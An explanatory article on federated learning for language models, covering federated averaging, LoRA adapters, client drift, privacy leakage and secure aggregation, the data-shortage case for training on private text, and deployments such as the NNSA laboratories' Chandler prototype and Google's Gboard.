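# Federated learning on private user data for language models: privacy guarantees and safety risks

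## How federated learning trains a language model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not hand over. Each party, called a *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central *server* only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines the changes from all clients into a new shared model and sends that out for more training. A client may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. The server belongs to whoever runs the training, often a technology company. In ordinary centralised training, the company first copies everyone's data into one data centre.

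The name "federated learning" and the standard algorithm come from a group at Google. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017, first circulated in 2016) proposed a way to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading it. Phone keyboards were one of its two main examples. People write messages quite differently from Wikipedia articles, so public text is a poor substitute for what they type, but typed text includes private information such as passwords. Typed text also needs no human labelling, because the next word a person types is the correct answer for the model to predict.

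A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. It uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, expresses the error as a single number called the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the list of slopes that gives those directions. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step over many small batches of text. The text can be stored in different places, as long as the resulting updates are combined in the same model.

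### One training round

Federated training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by several dozen researchers, give a template that fits most systems:

1. The server selects some of the clients that are available. A phone usually volunteers only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that its owner notices nothing.
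2. The server sends each selected client the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client runs gradient descent on its own data for a set number of steps and ends up with a local model slightly different from the one it received.
4. Each client returns its local model, or the difference between that model and the one it received. This difference is the *model update*.
5. The server averages what came back, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

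On phones, Avent and colleagues put the typical number of rounds at 500 to 10,000, spread over one to ten days.

The standard rule for the fifth step is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client k holds Nₖ samples and finishes the round with parameters wₖ, the new shared parameters are

w = Σ pₖwₖ, where pₖ = Nₖ / ΣN

and both sums run over the clients that took part in the round. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 samples, and after local training one particular parameter stands at 1.0 on the first client, 2.0 on the second and 3.0 on the third. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the server sets the parameter to 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.5. A plain average would have given 2.0. The server does the same for every other parameter in the model.

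Averaging the updates gives the same result as averaging the models. If the parameter was 2.2 at the start of the round, the three changes are −1.2, −0.2 and +0.8. Their weighted average is +0.3, and 2.2 + 0.3 is again 2.5.

The weights make every sample count equally, as it would if all the data were pooled. They also give large clients most of the influence, so the client with 600 samples supplied 1.8 of the 2.5. The server never sees the samples, so it has to rely on the count each client reports.

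### Why clients take many steps before averaging

In a more cautious scheme, each client takes a single gradient step before the server averages. This is the same as computing one gradient over all the participants' data, and it is safe, but it needs many rounds. Because phones compute quickly but upload slowly (at an assumed 1 MB per second or less), McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to let each client take many steps between uploads. They tested it on 10 million public posts from a social network, grouped by author into more than 500,000 simulated clients, with 200 clients in each round. The one-step method took 820 rounds to predict the next word correctly 10.5% of the time, while FedAvg took 35.

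Averaging two neural networks doesn't generally produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on 600 images each. The average of the two performed poorly when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. FedAvg starts every client from the same parameters each round, which is presumably why it works as well as it does. It can still fail if clients train too long between averages. With a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, very long local training made progress stall or reverse.

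### Phone networks and institutional networks

Federated learning began with phones, but the term now also covers a handful of organisations that train a model together without sharing their records. The literature calls the first setting *cross-device* and the second *cross-silo*. Avent and colleagues describe differences between the two that are large enough that a result in one may not hold in the other.

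| | Phone networks | Institutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Up to 10 billion devices | Typically 2 to 100 organisations |
| Taking part in one round | 50 to 5,000 devices | Potentially every member |
| Availability | A fraction at any time, mostly at night | Almost always |
| Identity | No client identifiers | Each client has a known name |
| Repeat participation | Probably once per training task | Potentially every round |
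| Dropouts | 5% or more in a round | Relatively few |

The boundary is loose. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) states that a network of institutions usually has dozens or hundreds of members but can have as few as two.

Large technology companies, which own both the app and the server, already use federated learning on phones in production. Adoption between institutions is still limited, according to Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025). For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, they interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects in hospitals, banks, software firms and universities. The projects most often broke down in negotiations over who would pay for the infrastructure, what privacy law required and what each member would gain. Much of the research tries to reduce the amount of data sent during training, which few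 interviewees considered a major problem. Twenty-one interviews are too few to measure how common each obstacle is, but they suggest that a better averaging rule alone would not persuade many hospitals to join.

### The three stages of training a chat model

Developers usually build a modern chat model in three stages, and federated learning does not suit all of them equally.

*Pretraining* comes first. The model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and much else. A pretrained model can continue a document but is unreliable at doing what a user asks. *Instruction tuning* addresses this by training the model further on pairs of an instruction and a good response, with the loss computed only on the response. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a software framework for federated training of large models, gives the example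 of a question about what ICML stands for, paired with the full name of the conference.

The last stage is *preference training*. Each sample contains an instruction and two responses, one of which people preferred. Ye and colleagues give the example of a request for help making a bomb, where the preferred response refuses and the other begins to comply. Training on many such pairs gives a chat model much of its *safety alignment*, its tendency to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful answers. In a federated system, the clients supply the data from which the model learns this tendency.

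The older method of preference training first fits a separate model to predict which response people will like, then trains the language model using those predictions. Ye and colleagues judged this a bad match for federated learning because it doubles the number of training phases and is prone to instability, and restarting a failed run across many clients takes substantial resources. They instead used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more probable relative to the other. They left out pretraining because it needs far more computing power than most clients have and does not work with the shortcut that makes the two later stages feasible for clients.

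### LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation reduces how much data each client has to send. A client that trained the full model would have to send all of it back in every round. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has about 8 billion parameters, according to the updated version of *When Foundation Model Meets Federated Learning* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). At two bytes per parameter, that is 16 GB, which would take nearly four and a half hours to upload at 1 MB per second.

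*LoRA* (2021) introduced a way to train a small add-on to a model while leaving the model itself unchanged. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. For a weight matrix W with d rows and m columns, LoRA freezes W and represents the change to it as the product of two thin matrices, A with d rows and r columns, and B with r rows and m columns. The layer then computes with W + αAB, where α is a scaling factor, and training adjusts only A and B. The number r, called the *rank*, is small; the experiments in *PLoRA* (2025) search over ranks from 8 to 128.

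Full training of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. If that ratio held across the whole 8-billion-parameter model, the upload would shrink from 16 GB to 125 MB and take about two minutes. Developers often attach adapters to only some of the matrices, which can save much more. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory use.

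In federated fine-tuning, every client keeps the same frozen base model, and the clients and server exchange only the adapters. Ye and colleagues also compressed the base model, which let them run each client on a single consumer graphics card, and 100 rounds took one to two hours per client. Averaging the adapters introduces a small error because the server averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products. For example, with one-by-one matrices, if one client has A = B = 1 and another has A = B = 3, their changes are 1 and 9, which average to 5, but the server's averaged adapter gives 2 × 2 = 4.

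Zhuang and colleagues note that the client must still hold the whole base model in memory and run it. This is the deciding constraint on phones. Drawing on Google's experience, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters in *Federated Learning in Practice*, and considered billions out of reach even with LoRA. Phones are improving, but the gap was a factor of several hundred. A "federated language model" may therefore be either a small network on phones that suggests the next word, or a large chat model for which institutions with adequate hardware jointly train an adapter.

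### Heterogeneous data and client drift

Centralised training shuffles its data so that each batch is a representative sample of the whole, but no client in a federated network holds such a sample. One hospital treats children and another treats cancer; one phone's owner writes in Portuguese and another mostly sends emoji. Such data is called *heterogeneous* or "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed).

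Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways clients can differ. Their inputs may differ, as when people write about different subjects. Some answers may be more common on some clients than on others, as when one age group uses an emoji that another never uses. Some clients have far more data than others. The same input may also call for different answers on different clients, since people finish the same sentence in different ways. This last difference is the hardest for a shared model to handle, because no single answer is right for every client. Timing also skews the data on phones, because they train while charging overnight, so the participants at any given hour come mostly from certain longitudes.

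Differences between clients' data cause harm during the local training between averages. Suppose two clients with equally many samples share a model with a single parameter w. The first client's loss is w², lowest at w = 0. The second client's loss is 9(w − 10)², which is much steeper and lowest at w = 10. The sum of the two losses is lowest at w = 9, where it is 90. If each client trains until it reaches its own minimum, the server averages 0 and 10 and gets 5, where the combined loss is 250. Another round does not help, because the clients return to 0 and 10. If each client instead took one small step before each averaging, the shared value would move gradually towards 9.

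This is called *client drift*. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved in *SCAFFOLD* that it slows FedAvg down even when every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients on all of its data, so unlucky sampling is not the cause. Smaller local steps reduce the drift but require more rounds.

How much this matters in practice is less clear than the proof might suggest. McMahan and colleagues trained a digit recogniser to 99% accuracy. When the images were distributed randomly among clients, the one-step method needed 626 rounds and the best FedAvg setting needed 18. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the one-step method needed 483 rounds and the best FedAvg setting needed 173, and some settings with several local steps were slower than the one-step method. But on Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, FedAvg did better on the uneven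 data than on a shuffled version, reaching its target in 41 rounds instead of 192. They conjectured that a few roles with many lines made long local training worthwhile. Sorting by digit is a deliberately extreme test, and the plays are probably closer to real clients' data.

SCAFFOLD, the correction that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, has each client keep a running estimate of the direction in which its own data pushes the model, while the server keeps the average of those estimates. At every local step, the client subtracts its own estimate and adds the average, so the model changes roughly as it would if the client were training on everyone's data. Each client has to store its estimate between rounds, which is easy for an institution, but a phone that takes part only once has no earlier estimate to use. Researchers still haven't settled which method is best. Ye and colleagues compared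 seven algorithms on large language models, including FedAvg and SCAFFOLD, and found that none was best in every case. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (2025) compares another method with both.

A perfect correction for drift would bring the server to the parameters with the lowest average loss. If clients want different answers to the same question, those parameters may not suit any of them particularly well, and Avent and colleagues suggest that each client may then need some form of separate model.

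### Who can see what

The raw data stays with the client. Other things travel, and different people are in a position to look at them:

- Whoever controls the server can read every update that arrives, in every round, next to the exact model from which the client computed it. An "honest-but-curious" operator follows the protocol and studies what comes in. A malicious one may also alter the protocol, for instance by sending out a doctored model.
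- Other clients receive the shared model in each round they join, but not one another's updates. With many participants the average hides a good deal. In a network of two institutions it hides nothing, because each can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's model exactly, provided it knows the weights. A client can also tamper with its own training and send back a harmful update, which is called poisoning.
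- The engineers who commissioned the training may see several finished models and intermediate versions, depending on what the system releases to them.
- Users of the finished model can put questions to it and study the answers. If the model runs on their own device, a determined user can extract the parameters too, and a phone model may sit on hundreds of millions of devices.

Keeping data local limits what the server's operator collects, but it does not by itself guarantee that nothing leaks. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that the scheme still requires some trust in the server, and they gave a simple example. If a model treats a text as a bag of words, with one set of parameters for each word in the vocabulary, a word the user never typed leaves its parameters unchanged. The non-zero entries in the update therefore reveal exactly which words the user typed. Updates from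 larger networks are harder to read because they combine the effects of different words, but an attacker can still sometimes reconstruct training text from an update, a technique known as gradient inversion.

Avent and colleagues state that the basic form of federated learning carries "no formal guarantee of privacy". Defenders of the method correctly point out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less, but this limit does not rule out an update that reveals all of that data.

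Daly and colleagues distinguish two aims that are easily confused. *Data minimisation* means that each party in the system sees only the data its task requires. *Anonymisation* means that the final outputs, including the trained model, do not vary significantly with whether any one person's data was included. Local training with immediate averaging serves the first aim, but local training does nothing to achieve the second. System designers can add secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates; differential privacy, which limits one person's effect on the result; or trusted execution environments, which are hardware that can prove which program it is running. Daly and colleagues warn that the word "federated" alone is never enough to describe a system's privacy, since it can apply to a system that uses all of these protections or none.

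## The proposal to train on private data when public text runs short

When Ye and colleagues presented OpenFedLLM in February 2024, they argued that language models improve with more training data but that good public text will run out within a few years. Hospitals, banks and other organisations hold plenty of good text that they cannot publish, but few have enough to train a strong model alone. Ye and colleagues therefore proposed that such organisations train one model together without moving their data.

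The link between data and performance is the least disputed part of the argument. By a 2022 rule of thumb, a given amount of computing power produces the best model with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so a larger model needs proportionally more text. As evidence that private text in particular is valuable, Ye and colleagues cited BloombergGPT, which was trained on private financial data spanning 40 years and did very well on financial tasks. But Bloomberg had enough data to train it without partners, so the example supports using private data more than it supports federation.

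The forecasters estimated the amount of public text, but nobody in this debate has measured how much usable private text there is. Ye and colleagues call it abundant without giving a figure. Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated*, say that private organisations control most of the world's data, and illustrate this with a picture they label "hypothetical".

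### The forecasts of 2022 and 2024

Ye and colleagues took their deadline from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated how much text existed and when growing training sets would use it up. They projected the growth in two ways: by extending the historical trend, and by calculating how much text the expected supply of computing power could make use of. For high-quality text, the median estimate was 2024 under both methods, and the 90% ranges ended in 2025. They expected low-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050.

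Villalobos and colleagues assumed that existing trends would continue and that nobody would find a much more efficient way to use data, but they described these assumptions as unrealistic. Based on a poll of some of Epoch's staff, they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040 at only about 20%. Ye and colleagues left out these reservations and called the exhaustion of public data "a disconcerting reality".

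Four months after OpenFedLLM appeared, Epoch moved the date back. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They now expected developers to be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032, with 80% confidence. The 2022 estimate of high-quality text had been about 10 trillion tokens, and two findings accounted for most of the difference:

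- In 2022, they had counted books, scientific papers and a similar amount of web text as high quality. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could make better training data than the curated collections. Web text is far more plentiful, so this raised the estimate fivefold.
- Developers can train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

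At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than this ratio recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta used about ten times the recommended text for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers generally used five times the recommended text, and would be gone by 2025 if they used 100 times. Developers could also enlarge the model while keeping the text fixed, which could provide the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains levelled off.

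Fortune (2024) quoted one of the forecasters, Tamay Besiroglu, comparing the use of human text to a gold rush that depletes a finite resource. The forecast was less alarming, because Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to spend more on alternatives as text grew scarce, and expected that spending to work.

They had also considered private text and set it aside. They thought developers were unlikely to use instant messages at scale, given the legal problems and the split of messages among competing platforms. Federated learning can train a model on text from many places without moving it, and it may ease some of the legal problems. But it gives competing companies no new reason to cooperate, and Kuo, Yadav and Smith's interviewees described projects that failed for lack of cooperation.

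### How developers have coped by 2026

According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), some leading researchers say the good public text has already run out, a state they call "peak data". Outsiders cannot check the claim, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training sets. Disclosed training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens, well above the 2022 estimate of 10 trillion and well below the revised estimate of 300 trillion, so the revised estimate looks better so far. Training compute, which outsiders can still estimate, has continued to rise.

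Developers have several other ways to get training material, and each one bears on the case for private text.

*Synthetic data* is text that a model writes for training other models. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a lack of human text in pretraining. Mixing it with human text can speed up training, sometimes by a factor of five to ten, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text. Models trained only on synthetic text still trail the leading ones. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a generator that writes new pretraining text grounded in existing human documents, so that a fixed collection yields more training text. Stanford HAI does report growing evidence that synthetic data works well after pretraining, for instruction tuning, alignment and reinforcement learning.

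*Better selection* reduces the amount of text that a model needs. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers focused on removing duplicates and choosing good text. The model has about a ninetieth of the parameters of xAI's Grok 4, and Stanford HAI describes their performance as comparable on several benchmarks. The gap is large on at least one of them, a mathematics competition where Stanford HAI's chart gives Olmo 3 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7%. This kind of selection also requires someone who can look through the whole collection, which nobody in a federated network can do.

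Developers now need tasks for *reinforcement learning* as well as text. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a fault in a program, and a grader, often an automatic test, scores the attempt. Training then makes successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI, found that the supply of good tasks had become a bottleneck. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. They cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on tasks and the simulated software in which models attempt them.

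Pretraining has grown less than the earlier trend implied. Each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 did not continue that trend in 2025. If pretraining grows more slowly, so does demand for text, and the stock of public text lasts longer.

*Licensing* gives a developer access to text that its owner would not give away. Amazon made a deal with the New York Times in May 2025, and Meta was reportedly talking to news organisations by mid-2025. The buyer receives the text itself, and so can read, filter and train on it in the ordinary way.

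Epoch AI is no longer very worried about the shortage. Its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, treats data as one of several inputs that could limit further growth. Summing up its work for 2025, Epoch judged all the bottlenecks it had examined "likely to be surmountable".

The deadline that made OpenFedLLM's proposal urgent has therefore passed without stopping developers from training models. Another argument for using private text would hold even if public text were unlimited. Some knowledge is absent from the public web, and neither filtering nor generating synthetic data can supply facts that appear only in a hospital's records or an engineering firm's reports.

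### What the OpenFedLLM experiments measured

Ye and colleagues ran the seven algorithms on eight datasets, six for instruction tuning and two for preference training. Besides FedAvg and SCAFFOLD, they included FedProx, which penalises a client's model for moving far from the shared one. The other four (FedAvgM, FedAdagrad, FedYogi and FedAdam) keep local training the same and change how the server applies the average, for example by retaining some of the direction of updates from earlier rounds.

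The general test used 20 clients with 20,000 samples between them. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked two clients, and each took ten training steps on a LoRA adapter for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The main measure was MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which a grader marks each answer out of ten. A client that trained only on its own data scored 2.84. The seven federated algorithms scored 13% to 23% higher, from 3.20 for FedProx to 3.49 for SCAFFOLD, with FedAvg at 3.35. Federating therefore raised the score by at least 0.36 points, more than the 0.29-point gap between the best and worst algorithms.

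Training required little time and communication from each client. By Ye and colleagues' figures, the 200 rounds would take each client two to four hours, and a client sent 4.2 million parameters per round, about 0.06% of the model.

A client training alone is a weak baseline, however. An even split would leave it with 1,000 samples, which it would see many times in a run of that length. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 38.7, while the federated models scored between 44.5 and 45.8. Ye and colleagues suggest that the federated models retained more of what they learned in pretraining because the combined data was more varied and they were less likely to overfit (to fit the training samples so closely that performance elsewhere suffers). If so, part of the measured benefit of federation comes from avoiding the damage that training alone does to the model.

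The main results show that clients do better training together than alone, which is what a client needs to know when deciding whether to join. They don't include a model trained on all 20,000 samples in one place, which would be a more informative comparison because it would show how much performance clients give up by keeping their data separate.

The clients were also simulated. Ye and colleagues divided public datasets at random, so each client's data was a fair sample of the whole. This largely removed heterogeneity, the main difficulty of federated learning. The experiment was meant to show the value of private human text, but it used public text, and GPT-4 had written the responses in the general dataset. This is a reasonable way to test software but weak evidence about training on private data from hospitals.

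#### The finance result

The abstract claims that any of the seven algorithms produces a model that beats GPT-4 on a financial benchmark "by a significant margin", while a client training alone does not. The task was to label the sentiment of short financial texts. The training answers averaged three tokens, so the task was closer to classification than to conversation. Fifty clients held 10,000 samples in total, about 200 each. The table gives accuracy on the three tests for which GPT-4 has a score.

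| | FPB | FiQA-SA | TFNS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.781 | 0.662 | 0.731 | 0.725 |
| GPT-4 | 0.834 | 0.545 | 0.813 | 0.731 |
| One client alone | 0.770 | 0.655 | 0.742 | 0.722 |
| FedAvg | 0.851 | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.863 | 0.854 |
| FedAdam | 0.828 | 0.800 | 0.777 | 0.802 |

On average the claim holds, but most of the margin comes from FiQA-SA, where GPT-4 scored below both GPT-3.5 and the client with 200 samples. On the other two tests, FedAvg averages 0.849 and GPT-4 0.824, so FedAvg's lead falls from about ten points to two and a half. FedAdam and FedYogi score below GPT-4 on both of those tests. The result shows that a small model trained on examples of a narrow task can beat a large general model at that task. Federated training helped the clients do this, but training on pooled examples might have worked as well or better.

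#### When the clients are specialists

One experiment used four clients that more closely resembled the organisations Ye and colleagues had in mind. Each had 5,000 samples from a different field: general instructions, mathematics, code and finance. The shared FedAvg model had the best average rank across the four fields. The general client's score on the first turn of MT-Bench rose from 4.29 to 4.60.

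The other three clients each did better in their own field by training alone. The finance client scored 0.834 on its test alone, and the shared model scored 0.805. For mathematics the figures were 0.153 and 0.111, and for code 0.165 and 0.134. A bank that wanted a model only for banking would have done better to stay out of this network. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the problem for finance and, like Avent and colleagues, suggest giving each client a somewhat different model. The gains in the earlier experiments came from clients that all held the same kind of data, and organisations that do are often competitors.

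### A shortage in one stage and a remedy for another

The forecasts of a text shortage concern pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens. OpenFedLLM, by Ye and colleagues, covers only the stages after pretraining, so its proposed remedy applies to a different stage from the shortage it describes.

The 20,000 samples in the general experiment average 184 tokens each, for a total of about 3.7 million tokens. Epoch's estimate of the public stock of text is some 80 million times larger, so even thousands of networks with that much data would not noticeably extend the supply of pretraining text.

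Instruction tuning is also the stage where substitutes for private data work best. Stanford HAI finds synthetic data effective there, and the GPT-4 responses in Ye and colleagues' own experiments are an example. A developer short of instruction data can have a model write more. The developer would turn to a bank or hospital for knowledge or examples that no available model can produce. In that case, 20,000 good examples might be worth having even though they are a tiny amount of text.

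To relieve the shortage itself, organisations would have to pretrain together. This is harder because pretraining updates the whole model, so clients can no longer exchange only small adapters. Chips in a data centre exchange gradients after every step over very fast connections. Ordinary links between cities are too slow for this, so institutions would have to train for many steps between exchanges, as FedAvg allows, and accept the risk of drift.

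### Pretraining across institutions

Sani and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge and the company Flower Labs, built a system called Photon for this purpose. Each institution trains the full model, not an adapter. The server averages the institutions' changes to the model, treats the average as a gradient, and passes it to an optimiser, which decides how far to move the shared model in that direction. An institution can take part with a single machine containing one to eight graphics processors. Photon can also pair an organisation that has data with a trusted partner that has the hardware.

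By 2024, they had trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and reported performance competitive with central training, with much less communication. They also found that larger models needed to exchange updates less often than small ones and were less affected by differences in clients' data or by clients missing rounds. If this holds at larger sizes, drift may be less of an obstacle for language models than earlier work on small networks suggested.

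Sani and colleagues hope that Photon will let data-rich organisations lead pretraining, which companies with the most computing power now dominate. Seven billion parameters is a respectable size for a research project, but according to Stanford HAI, the reported sizes of leading models had been around a trillion parameters for three years. The result makes federated pretraining look technically plausible, but it doesn't show that data-rich organisations want to do it.

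Three American laboratories want to train a shared model on records that they cannot easily give to each other. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore work on nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration. Sandia announced a prototype, called Chandler, in December 2025 in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025). The laboratories train it with Nvidia's open-source federated-learning software. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing for the agency programme that funded the work, said the eventual aim is to train and retrain models on classified data.

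Carlson's August 2026 slides, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, describe how the laboratories start from Meta's Llama models and use *continued pretraining*, which means giving a finished model more next-token training on new text. This suits an organisation that wants to add specialist knowledge without the expense of training a model from scratch. A common alternative is to have a general model look up documents as it answers, but Carlson considers this less useful here because the laboratories cannot easily share the documents.

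For a test, the laboratories used about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers posted online since January 2024, after the Llama models' training data ended. Because the papers are public, the laboratories could also train a model on the pooled data, a comparison missing from Ye and colleagues' main results. They split the collection three ways, ran eight rounds of averaging, and used the same total number of training steps as in the pooled run.

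| Llama model | All the text at one site | Sandia's third alone | Three sites, federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion parameters | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion parameters | 38 hours | 12 hours | In progress |

The 70-billion-parameter runs were faster than the 8-billion ones because they used many more processors. Federated training took less time than the pooled run because three sites worked at once. With no overhead, it would have taken about as long as training on Sandia's third of the data alone, so coordination added 4 hours for the smallest model and 13 for the next, including any time jobs spent queued. Carlson gives no matching scores for the models' quality, although comparing quality was the stated reason for using public papers. That comparison would show how much federation reduces quality.

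The size of the models caused problems throughout the project. One copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 130 GB, and the machine that does the averaging needs memory for several copies. The Nvidia software improved enough during the project that memory stopped being the bottleneck. Failures became more likely as models grew, partly because the server and all the clients had to stay connected even though they had nothing to send one another for most of the run. Carlson concludes that there are "still barriers to widespread adoption at the labs".

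The laboratories have also begun assembling their own text. The three collections are uneven in size. Sandia's first batch is about 150 million tokens, which is negligible next to the 300 trillion tokens of public text. The laboratories are collecting this text because commercial models were not trained on the relevant documents and answer their questions badly, not because they are trying to fix a global shortage. Their collections are the clearest example of private text being valuable for its content.

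It is also a favourable case for federation. The three partners belong to the same agency, share a mission and own some of the fastest computers in the world, including Livermore's El Capitan. They still needed a memorandum of understanding before they could exchange parameters. Three hospitals would not have such computers and usually would not have a common funder. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effort at Argonne, another American national laboratory, and gives the volume of scientific data as a further reason to train where the data is stored.

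Storing data locally does not ensure that the prototype keeps it private. Sandia Lab News reports that research will continue into how to stop the model from memorising or reproducing the laboratories' data. If it did either, anyone who received the parameters might be able to recover text that its owner had never agreed to share.

### Training centrally on users' chats

The main alternative to federated training is centralized training, which is much simpler. A company that runs a chatbot already has its users' conversations on its own servers and can train on them there if its terms permit.

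By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both trained models on conversations from personal accounts, and both let users refuse. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations unless the user switched the setting off. Anthropic had generally not trained on consumers' chats, but in August 2025 it asked people with free and paid personal accounts to choose, on a form with permission already switched on. If they left it on, Anthropic could keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Both companies excluded business customers' data by default.

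Federated learning adds little privacy for such chats. The model runs on the company's servers, so the user has to send the text there to get an answer. Training on the user's device would not hide the text from the company, which has already received it, and a phone cannot train a model with many billions of parameters. The company could promise not to keep the text, but then the protection would come from the promise and not from federated learning.

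Central training also lets the company inspect what it trains on. It can remove duplicates, strip out names and discard harmful conversations, or turn useful exchanges into tasks for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can use its users' data in this way. Ye and colleagues list data selection as an unsolved problem for federated training, because a client cannot tell whether its samples are good or unusual compared with everyone else's. They note that this makes it hard to set a threshold for excluding samples.

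Under central training, users depend on the company keeping to its policy, which can change, as Anthropic's did. If the setting is on by default, the company also collects data from people who never thought about it. Federated learning limits what the company holds, which helps users if its servers are breached or its terms change. Consent is still needed, because people have as much reason to want a say when their phone trains a model on their messages as when those messages go to a data centre.

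Training on chat logs and federated learning mostly draw on different data. Developers already hold plenty of chat logs, which show what people ask of a chatbot. But they exclude business customers' data by default, which leaves out much of the material that Ye and colleagues wanted to reach, such as patient notes and bank records. Owners of that material can license it, train their own model on it, or join a federated network. Federated learning suits owners who have too little data to train a useful model alone, will not hand over their text, and trust partners with similar data enough to share a model with them.

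## Google's phone keyboard and its privacy guarantees

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, trains its language models on what its users type. The models suggest the next word, complete phrases and re-rank the possible readings of a badly typed word. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google built a proof of concept for federated learning in 2017, and that the method has since become its default way of training these models on users' data.

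In the early years, Gboard used plain federated averaging, and only Google's own rules kept the server's operators from reading an individual phone's update. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a training service that a separate team runs, with strict limits on access and a privacy review for each new use. The service keeps no record of individual updates, and users can switch the training off. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders could not verify them.

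### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates to average them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a protocol that lets the server learn this sum and nothing else about the updates.

Suppose phone A's update is 3 and phone B's is 5. The phones secretly agree on a random number, say 7. A adds it and sends 3 + 7 = 10. B subtracts it and sends 5 − 7 = −2. The server adds 10 and −2 and gets 8, the correct total, without learning either phone's update.

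The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. On a clock with 100 positions, B would send 98 instead of −2. Every number from 0 to 99 is then equally likely, whatever B's update was, so the masked number alone reveals nothing about it. With more phones, each pair shares its own mask, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. An update has millions of entries and each needs a mask, so each pair agrees on one short secret and both phones generate the same list of masks from it.

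Phones often lose their connection partway through. If B disconnects after A has sent 10, the server cannot remove the 7. Each phone therefore splits the secret behind its masks into pieces and gives one to every other phone. If enough of them send their pieces to the server, it can rebuild the missing phone's masks. But if B was only slow, and its −2 arrives after the server has rebuilt the 7, the server can work out B's 5. To prevent this, each phone also adds a private random number to what it sends and splits that number into pieces too. The other phones will send the server the pieces it needs to remove either B's shared masks or its private number, but never both.

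Bonawitz and colleagues designed the protocol to tolerate the loss of up to a third of the phones. With about a thousand phones and a million parameters, each phone uploads 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. The protocol protects users from an honest-but-curious operator. A malicious operator is harder to stop, because phones cannot identify each other independently and must exchange keys through the server, which could substitute its own. Bonawitz and colleagues accepted this risk, arguing that the code for the exchange was small enough for outsiders to audit and that an attacker who broke in afterwards would gain nothing from old traffic.

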